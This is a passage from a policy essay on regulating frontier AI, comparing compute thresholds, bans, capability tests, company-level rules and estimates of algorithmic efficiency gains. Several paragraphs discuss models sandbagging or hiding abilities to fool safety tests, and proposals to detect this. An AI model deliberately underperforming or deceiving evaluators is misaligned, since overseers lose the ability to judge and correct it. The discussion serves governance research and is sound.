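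Some researchers would account for better algorithms by measuring "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for progress in algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But the adjustment depends on how performance is measured, and researchers haven't agreed on a measure. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now.

### How many models a screen would catch

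Needless reviews are a small burden only if there are few of them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will exceed various amounts of training compute. When they wrote in April 2025, about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. The table shows their median forecasts of the running total, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

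| Training compute | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

They got these figures by projecting the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed 30 to 40 per cent of it will go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they ran the same method on 2020 to 2023, the actual counts fell within its intervals.

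The intervals are wide because published estimates of the share of compute that goes into training vary a great deal. The medians are probably a little low, because the underlying database lists only notable models. The totals also don't correspond directly to the European Commission's workload, since some of the models will never be available in Europe, and companies that modify existing models may add to the work.

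Even so, a regulator with a fixed threshold should expect several times as many models in 2028 as in 2025. If the forecast's median is right, a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP imposed in April 2025 would have prevented about 135 models by the end of 2028, most of them presumably harmless.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. A regulator could, for example, examine every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals running from 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing around a number like that. The rule also fits Transformer's argument that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

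The drawback of a moving threshold is that models of a given size eventually fall below it. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the recent trend in training compute according to Heim and Koessler, a new model as large as today's largest would escape examination in about 20 months. That is fine if tests have shown models of that size to be safe, but not if they found something dangerous, because training a larger model doesn't remove the danger. Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators override the threshold.

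A relative threshold makes no sense as a cap on training runs. Suppose a treaty banned any run that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. If everyone obeyed, the record would never change, so the limit would work just like a fixed number. If somebody cheated and trained a model with ten times the record amount of compute, the legal limit for everyone else would rise tenfold.

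A ceiling that stayed slightly above the record would be worse. If each new run could use twice the compute of the last, ten successive runs could raise the record about a thousandfold without anyone breaking the rules.

### How a supporter of the ban could reply

A screen depends on its tests, and supporters of screens acknowledge that the tests are poor. Like MIRI, Heim and Koessler doubt that tests can show a model to be safe, and they also list other problems. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. Companies may choose tests that suit them, and either a company or a deceptive model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators may lack the expertise to check, and in 2024 there was no mature industry of outside testers to do it for them.

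Someone who wants a ban can accept all of this and conclude that q, the chance that tests miss a danger, is large. It may be largest for the most dangerous models, because a system able to act against its developers might also be able to fool their tests. MIRI adds that tests come too late if the danger begins during training.

Supporters of a ban could also point out that Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone. They relax their usual objection further when a threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies, but their example, requiring large cloud providers to check who their customers are, is far milder than a ban. A pause on only the largest training runs would come closer to affecting just a few rich companies than MIRI's much lower limit would.

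A ban would still be hard to treat as just another precaution. Heim and Koessler want developers to be able to show that a precaution is unnecessary, but under a ban developers couldn't build the model they would need to test. MIRI's draft allows tests on smaller models, but these would provide only indirect evidence about models above the limit.

A government could also combine the two approaches. Pistillo and colleagues describe the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a law proposed in the United States in 2024. Developers of smaller models would have to register them and run standard tests, while developers of larger ones would need a permit before training. Other proposals they list add a higher threshold, above which nobody could train a model without a special exception. Requiring a permit would let officials refuse before training starts, but they would have to decide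 without a finished model to test.

### Who acts on an alarming result

A regulator can use compute to choose which models to test, but someone still has to decide what to do when the results are bad. Transformer says that restrictions should follow from the test results, but doesn't specify which results or which restrictions. Koessler and colleagues give several options for a company whose estimated risk is too high. It might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the activity. It might instead need a regulator's permission to continue, or have to let outsiders run more tests.

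A board that has just paid for an expensive training run has a reason to let it continue. Koessler and colleagues recognise that companies will be tempted to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable, so they recommend that companies set their limits in advance. They admit that this would also tempt companies to produce low estimates of the risk. They call regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much, but most of their immediate advice is for companies.

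When a model is tested also matters. A bad result halfway through training could stop the run, but by the time of a test just before release, the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. Heim and Koessler want tests to cover the improved version that people will use, which favours testing late. They would repeat the tests periodically and for each new family of models, but a developer could still make a model more dangerous between tests.

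A treaty would make these decisions harder, because the country that finds a danger may not be the one that can stop it. If American testers found that a model could act against its developers, China would want to know at once and might want a say in whether training continued. The screening proposals mainly concern domestic regulation, and they don't settle whether China would get that say.

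## The case for regulating something other than training compute

Some critics think regulators shouldn't start by counting operations, as both a ban and a screen do. Hooker (2024) makes the fullest case for this view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concludes that the thresholds in the EU Act and the Biden order are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

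Sara Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the language model developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Cohere has a financial interest in how governments regulate models, but it isn't obvious which policy would benefit it. Few models at the time reached the thresholds, so most developers avoided the extra duties, and the broader measures that Cohere prefers could apply to more developers.

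Hooker was criticising screening thresholds. Some of her objections are more serious for a ban, and others hardly apply to one.

### Compute buys different amounts of capability

Hooker's main argument is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Developers can remove duplicates and junk from the training data and get the same performance with fewer operations. They can teach a model to follow instructions, or let it search documents and use other software, with few or no extra training operations. They can also use more compute when the model runs, which a training total leaves out.

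As evidence, she points to small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because she compares the models' parameter counts rather than their training compute.

Her point about new designs is stronger. Convolutional neural networks transformed image recognition in 2012, and a curve fitted to earlier systems would have been useless for predicting later ones. Hooker expects this to happen again because today's networks learn inefficiently. Training minimises average error, so common patterns dominate and the model learns rare ones slowly. Much of the compute in a larger model goes into learning those rare patterns, and a design that learned them more directly could need far less.

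Transformer replies that the leading language models have consistently been trained with the most compute, even if smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Both claims can be true, because the best model of any given year may be among the largest while the compute needed to match it falls every year after. Transformer's point matters more to a regulator looking for new dangers, but a treaty has to last, so Hooker's point matters more there.

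This objection applies to any compute rule, even one that regulators update every year, because they would learn of a better design only after someone had used it. MIRI's team accepts this, so its draft also restricts research.

### Fixed numbers go out of date

Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. She argues that fixed thresholds work well for stable quantities such as birth weight, where babies below a set weight get extra care. Newborns will weigh about the same in ten years, but the distribution of training compute is skewed and shifts quickly, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated.

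The Biden order's lower threshold for biological models was outdated almost immediately. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, was trained with six times the threshold of 10^23 operations, and Hooker says that such models didn't seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. The threshold probably didn't cover Galactica, a science model that can work with biological sequences, because most of its training data wasn't biological sequences.

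She would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 per cent of the median, so the threshold moves with incomes. Like the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning consider, this would give regulators a steady workload, and it would also cover models that people already use.

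These complaints are about fixed or badly chosen numbers, and Hooker would still allow compute as one part of the index. But her remedy, like other moving thresholds, works only for screening models, not for banning them. If a treaty banned the top 5 per cent and everyone obeyed, the next year's top 5 per cent would be weaker models, which the treaty would also ban.

### Arguments about what to count

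In 2024 the laws gave little guidance on how to count FLOP, and Hooker lists cases where the method matters. A "mixture of experts" model sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised parts. Hooker would count the operations for all the parts, not only those in use. Other systems average the answers of several models or feed one model's output into the next. Successive developers may each train an open-weight model further, and possibly none of them knows the total.

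Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add some harder cases. A regulator would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all the compute used to run a model becomes training compute if the model keeps learning after release. A model above the threshold might also help design a more efficient successor that falls below it, and the regulator would have to decide whether the rules for the first model also apply to the successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that these questions have many possible answers, that American states will choose different ones, and that companies will arrange their training to suit the rules.

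The European Commission has since answered several such questions, but its answers can create new loopholes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project don't count, developers can exclude much of their work from the total. It also supports counting the teacher models used in distillation.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that thresholds also become harder to enforce when developers spread training over many sites, though he doubts the most extreme forms of this will ever be practical.

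Most of these problems are reasons to define training compute better rather than to measure something else. Under a treaty, though, a dispute over a count near the limit could lead one government to accuse the other of cheating, so the two would need to agree on counting rules before agreeing on a limit.

### The same compute, different risks

Hooker points out that a compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Cohere adds that risk depends on where people use a model. It compares compute to wattage, which doesn't show whether the electricity is running a fridge or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive, for example, can do much less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes.

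Changing the threshold would not fix this, so the objection holds against every compute rule aimed at everyday harms such as medical errors, bias or misinformation. Hooker and Cohere care a great deal about those harms and object that high thresholds exclude the models causing them now.

MIRI is worried instead about a superintelligence that acts against people. Such a system could do harm even if nobody deployed it carelessly, so the context of use matters much less. Safety training would matter if it worked, because two equally capable systems could differ in how safe they are. But MIRI doesn't think anyone can yet build a safe superintelligence or prove that they have.

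### Thresholds for capabilities

The most prominent recent proposal for capability thresholds is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore mainly about whether safe development is possible, and only secondarily about whether to regulate training compute.

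He wants slower development instead, and proposes legislation based on five principles. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, describes them in some detail:

- Developers would assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release.
- A government body or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.
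- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- After a big jump in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation.
- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could block their training or deployment.

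The fifth principle is a capability threshold that can stop a training run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also voluntarily postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so Amodei, its chief executive, has strong financial reasons to prefer slowing development to stopping it.

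Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the danger than compute thresholds are, but they depend on tests, which can understate what a model can do. AI Futures Project thinks regulators could probably catch a company that made its model underperform on purpose. They could train the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden skills appeared, and have automated auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate sabotage. Both methods need deep access to the model and the company. An American agency might get that access to an American company, but the United States and China would be reluctant to give it to each other.

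There is also little agreement about which tests to use. The EU Act requires companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, but Bommasani (2025) says in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that scientists haven't agreed on what those are. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A rule that applied only after clear signs of danger would defeat much of the purpose of early regulation, which is to gather evidence before the danger is obvious.

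AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that avoids some of these problems. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would check when the model finished training instead of what it can do, although they would still have to decide which activities count as AI research.

AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, for example to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would each estimate the risk, and regulators would take a weighted average. Such a limit targets the right thing, but AI Futures Project admits that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute rule that applies equally to everyone. If the United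 States and China each appointed assessors, neither would have an obvious reason to accept the other's estimates.

Heim and Koessler favor using compute and capability thresholds together. They expect capability thresholds to become more important, but as a supplement to compute thresholds.

### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their rules would apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. Frontier systems each cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms make them. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products are risky and change quickly.

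A rule that applies to a whole company covers every model the company makes. That would include models like OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding in 2024 but almost certainly would have fallen below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The rule could also cover the company's practices, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets or stops insiders from sabotaging its safety systems.

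Thresholds based on a developer's size could miss small companies that build important models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises this objection and gives DeepSeek as an example.

Spending also tracks compute, which is one of a frontier developer's main costs. One of the triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest is spending on compute, so their threshold is close to a compute threshold for a whole year's work. An annual total has advantages, since nobody has to divide it among individual models and a developer gains nothing by splitting one large project into several smaller ones. But if a better method makes a dangerous model cheap to train, a company that spends too little to be covered can still train it.

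The bigger difficulty for a treaty is that a company threshold only identifies whom to watch, so governments would still need another measure to define a forbidden training run. Inspectors might also find no reliable accounts to examine if the developer were a military laboratory.

### Combined thresholds

Bommasani describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off. Regulators can measure compute reliably, but it may be a poor guide to risk. Data on how people use a model may be a better guide but are hard to collect. He suggests that a threshold based on both compute and test results might work better than one based on either alone. Hooker's index follows the same idea, and Cohere would also consider how many people a model affects. The California report says that if regulators use compute at all, it may work best as a first filter, and that they shouldn't use it alone.

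How a regulator combines measures matters as much as which ones it picks. Suppose, to use invented figures, that compute thresholds and tests each catch 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either measure alone | 70% | 10% |
| A model is covered if it fails one or both | 91% | 19% |
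| A model is covered only if it fails both | 49% | 1% |

The second rule's false alarms are acceptable in a screen, because a wrongly flagged model only needs a review. A ban based on the third rule would block few harmless models but would miss half of the dangerous ones.

The EU Act resembles the second rule, since the Commission can also designate models below the Act's threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act allows it to use "indicators and benchmarks" to do so. Anthropic's proposal is closer to the third. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company below both financial thresholds would not be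 covered, even if its model were equally dangerous. The proposal starts with compute, but Anthropic wants to move to capability thresholds eventually.

A rule that requires test results as well as a FLOP count still has the problem of timing, because inspectors can't apply it in full until there is a model to test.

### Rules for uses

Another option is to regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. A hospital that used AI to summarise patients' notes would have to meet medical standards, however much compute the developer had used to train the model. Supporters say this leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the burden would be light. They cite the EU AI Act and a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, and argue that the cost of compliance can discourage customers from adopting AI, which also hurts developers.

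Rules on uses suit the harms that Cohere describes, where an identifiable organisation deploys a model in a known setting. They suit deliberate misuse less well, because identity fraud is already illegal and someone planning a biological attack won't apply for a licence. Rules on uses also do nothing about a system that acts against its developers during training, before it has any users.

### How the options compare

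The table compares the options on four questions that matter for a treaty. It includes perplexity, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI has proposed as a threshold. The entries are rough judgements, and several depend on how much access inspectors get.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can a distrustful state verify it? | Hard to game? | Tracks the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, closely | Mostly, for large runs at known sites | Partly; a better method gets more from the same compute | Loosely |
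| Capability tests | No, only as a forecast | Only with access to the model | Not without deep access | Fairly well, if the tests bring out the danger |
| Company spending | Yes, from budgets | Poorly, if the accounts are secret | Partly; small or separate firms can stay below the line | Loosely, much as compute does |
| Compute and tests combined | Only the compute part | Only the compute part, without access to the model | Harder if failing either is enough | Probably better than compute alone |
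| Uses | No | No, there are too many users | No, users can hide what they do | Well for ordinary harms, badly for loss of control |
| Perplexity | Roughly, if the method is familiar | Only with access to the model | Unclear | General ability more than specific dangers |

Compute does best on the first two questions, which a ban depends on most, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* credits it with the same strengths. It is weak on the last question. Capability tests have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so they are more useful to a national regulator with legal power over a company than to a government trying to check on a rival.

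### What a treaty would need from a substitute

Before a treaty could rely on capability tests, researchers would have to show that they can predict dangerous abilities early enough to stop a training run. They could publish forecasts when training starts, based on smaller models or early test results, and compare them with what the finished model can do. A few correct forecasts wouldn't be enough, because the treaty would depend most on the forecast for a model unlike any before it.

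Researchers would also have to measure how often tests miss a hidden ability. One team could train models to conceal a harmless skill, and another team could try to find it without knowing which models had it. The proportion the second team missed would give a first estimate of q, the failure rate in the earlier comparison of screens and bans. That estimate would probably be too low for a system much better at hiding abilities than the first team.

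American and Chinese testers would then have to examine the same models separately and reach the same conclusions, without learning enough to copy the models. Finally, the tests would have to identify dangerous models that a compute limit would miss, without flagging so many harmless ones that governments stopped enforcing the rule.

Laws like the one Amodei proposes could supply some of this evidence. If companies had to assess each model's risks at the start of training and let outsiders test it later, regulators could see how good the early assessments were. Rival governments would need a joint trial to find out whether they trust each other's tests, and they could start with older models that neither side minds sharing.

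## Small capable models and falling compute requirements

A fixed compute limit protects people only while nobody can train a dangerous model within it. How long the protection lasts depends on how much capability a developer can get from a given amount of training compute, and on how fast better methods and data increase that capability. Researchers have estimated both, but their estimates of the speed differ so much that the same limit could protect people for many years or for little more than one year.

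### How well compute predicts test scores

Test scores follow compute most closely when a developer changes the scale of training and little else. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple on models with up to 17 billion parameters. For models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, they found that accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) follows a simple formula:

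−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses if the test is multiple-choice. C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q rises towards 1. The researchers fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used them to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. They were nearly perfect on a science quiz but off by 13 per cent of the score on one coding test.

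Training compute can help a company plan its next model, but it is a weaker guide for a treaty body, which would have to compare models from companies that use different data and methods. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 models from a public leaderboard. Among frontier models, the logarithm of training compute explained more than 91 per cent of the variation in two general measures of capability, one built from benchmark scores and the other from people's choices between two models' answers. But the paper counted a model as frontier only if no model with less compute beat it. This selection excluded models that made poor use of their compute, so scores along the frontier couldn't fall as compute rose.

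The team also used all 38 models to test how well earlier models predict the benchmark scores of later ones. Predictions from compute were typically off by about 10 percentage points, and predictions from release date by 15. But for later frontier models, the best forecast from release date was off by about 8 points, and the best from compute by about 10. Release date may have done so well because it reflects better methods as well as growing compute. These figures come from few models, and the compute estimates leave out post-training.

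Even if compute correlates strongly with capability over a wide range, it may also be a poor guide to differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute. Suppose compute explains 91 per cent of the variation in capability among models spread evenly over four powers of ten in compute. With the same scatter, it would explain only about 39 per cent among models within a single power of ten, and 13 per cent among models within a factor of three. This is a bigger problem for a freeze on capabilities than for a limit meant only to prevent superintelligence.

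*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it estimates the score that about 98 per cent of models stay below at a given amount of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, that score is 83 per cent on following instructions, 56 per cent on professional knowledge, 54 per cent on hard competition mathematics and 42 per cent on graduate-level science.

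The researchers then fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks the curves barely moved, and models released up to March 2026 mostly stayed below them. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising, mostly among high-compute models.

This is some of the best evidence for a fixed limit, because a rapid improvement in methods should have raised all the curves. However, the main check is fairly easy to pass. It compares models from one quarter with those from the next, and a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended 98 per cent by only 3.6 percentage points on average, against 2.2 for the curves. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling at any time.

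### Small models that match much larger ones

Hooker's example of a small model beating a large one compared parameter counts. Some newer cases also allow a comparison of training compute.

The data for MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) include an extreme pair of models. Llama 3.1 405B, the 405-billion-parameter model from the first section, came out in July 2024 and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A year later EXAONE 4.0, a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, also scored at least 25 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Even if LG had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as much text as any model mentioned so far, the 6ND formula would give only 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/150 of Llama's compute.

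The comparison between EXAONE and Llama is weak evidence, because EXAONE's score doesn't establish that it would be as useful as Llama in ordinary work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic admitted having "no idea what's going on with that model". Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and a tiny model may have more to gain from this than a large one.

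DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, is a stronger example, though it isn't a small model. It took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of Llama's compute, and scored 65.9 on the same index, where Llama had scored below 30. Its training compute was still nearly four times MIRI's limit.

A third comparison holds training compute constant. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 2020 with gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this case that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

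Small models have caught up more in some areas than in others. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on hard mathematics between the earliest and latest models in their data, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on professional knowledge. A small model has less room to store facts, which may explain the difference.

Some of the small models that look like evidence against compute limits might be illegal under such a limit. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's limit.

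Among the largest models too, a newer one seems to have done better with less compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The difference is about as large as a typical year of progress by the best models. If Epoch AI is right, a limit set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

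OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so all this depends on outside estimates. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that GPT-5 is built on the same base model as the older GPT-4o, and that its gains came from post-training. OpenAI may also have used GPT-4.5 to help train GPT-5. If so, GPT-5 depended on a model that took more compute to train, and a limit that stopped GPT-4.5 would have hindered GPT-5 too.

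### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually measure it by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

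The measured saving in compute depends on the performance target. Early methods can often reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so later methods save less there. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that Hernandez and Brown's figure could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

The usual estimate for language models is that compute requirements fall by a factor of three a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumes that better methods have the same effect as exponential growth in model size and data. The paper estimates the growth rates by fitting them to language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out much of what has improved models since.

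Ho and colleagues fitted a more recent estimate with this equation:

capability = k × ln F + b

Capability is modeled as a function of training compute, F, measured in FLOP, and the quality of the methods and data, b. The coefficient k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln F. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models. The developer trained each family with one recipe at four sizes, so differences within a family should come from scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with ln F lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which cuts the compute required by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly six.

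The factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. Two of the three Llama families give a factor of 4 or 5, and the third gives 20. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because much of the compute behind them goes into a teacher model.

By the same figures, the best models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale, and better methods and data would contribute about 0.3 points of that even if compute stayed constant. A cap on compute without limits on research would therefore remove a little less than half of the annual progress. Models trained at the cap could still make a gain like that from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in about two years.

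Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each of thirteen score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each level was nearly 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some relied on only two or three models.

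The critic on LessWrong suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. Without those two models, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the results were too high, partly because newer models are tuned to benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Scher and the critic agreed that a factor of three is too low for catching up. Overall, Scher expects a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true number lies between 2 and 200.

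These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. One covers pre-training alone, another includes some effects of post-training, and MIRI's counts anything that helps a follower, including data made by stronger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns that three well-known estimates, all threefold or fourfold a year, don't independently confirm one another, because they also measure different things.

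Companies with better methods often also have more compute, so it is hard to tell which improved their models. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the older estimate up to nine times smaller. After weighing all of this, Epoch AI's rough guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

### How long a fixed limit would last

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, something that takes 10^26 FLOP now will fit under a limit of 10^24 after this many years:

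years = ln 100 ÷ ln r

The table also includes a model that takes 10^27 FLOP, about the rough figure given earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis of the estimate | Years for 10^26 to fit under 10^24 | Years for 10^27 to fit under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | Many benchmarks, without distilled models | 2.6 | 3.9 |
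| 10 times | Informal best guess, all training | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 times | Catching up, median | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | Catching up, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A treaty body could respond by lowering the limit. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, keeping the limit equally strict would mean cutting it to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 16 H100 chips could complete a run of 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in four months. Enforcement would get harder with each cut because inspectors would have to monitor smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Even with the older figure of a threefold annual fall in compute requirements, a training run that costs $100 million would cost about $26 million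 a year later.

The bottom two rows describe how fast developers catch up to a level that a larger model has already reached, often with help from that model's outputs. Under a ban, nobody could legally build the larger model first. These rates are therefore a fair guide to how soon a small new model could match the systems that exist when the treaty starts, but not to how soon one could become superintelligent. The rate at which capability rises at constant compute is a better guide to that, and the 6-times estimate is closer to measuring it.

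Catching up still matters if existing systems are dangerous. Open-weight models are a particular concern because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. They have generally trailed the best closed models, but the delay can be short. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. If an open-weight developer is six months behind and compute requirements fall sixfold a year, it needs only about 40 per cent of the compute the leader used. A treaty could therefore slow the leading developers and still allow others to catch up.

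### Would limits on research slow the decline?

MIRI's answer to the problem in the table is that its treaty would also restrict research. This would be worthwhile even if some research escaped the restrictions, because halving the pace of progress, measured in powers of ten per year, would double every period in the table. Cutting the pace by nine-tenths would stretch the 2.6 years in the second row to about 26.

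How well restrictions could work depends on where the efficiency gains come from. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gain each year implies a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. The designs of the two models don't look different enough to explain that.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for earlier estimates of efficiency gains by experiment. They swapped the components of a small modern transformer for older ones, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. All the changes they tested, including the move to transformers from the earlier LSTM design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, compared with the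 22,000 that older research had implied for 2012 to 2023.

Their explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the large runs of 2023, they got a 3,360-fold total saving. On a logarithmic scale, nearly nine-tenths of that came from switching to transformers and from Hoffmann and colleagues' better division of compute between parameters and data.

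If this is right, a cap on compute would also slow gains in efficiency. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas would have come from a few old ideas that work better at greater scale, and the cap would end those gains. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise the next big idea, because it might look unremarkable in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI offers some support by quoting OpenAI researcher Alex Paino, who says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

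I would be cautious about resting a treaty on it, though.

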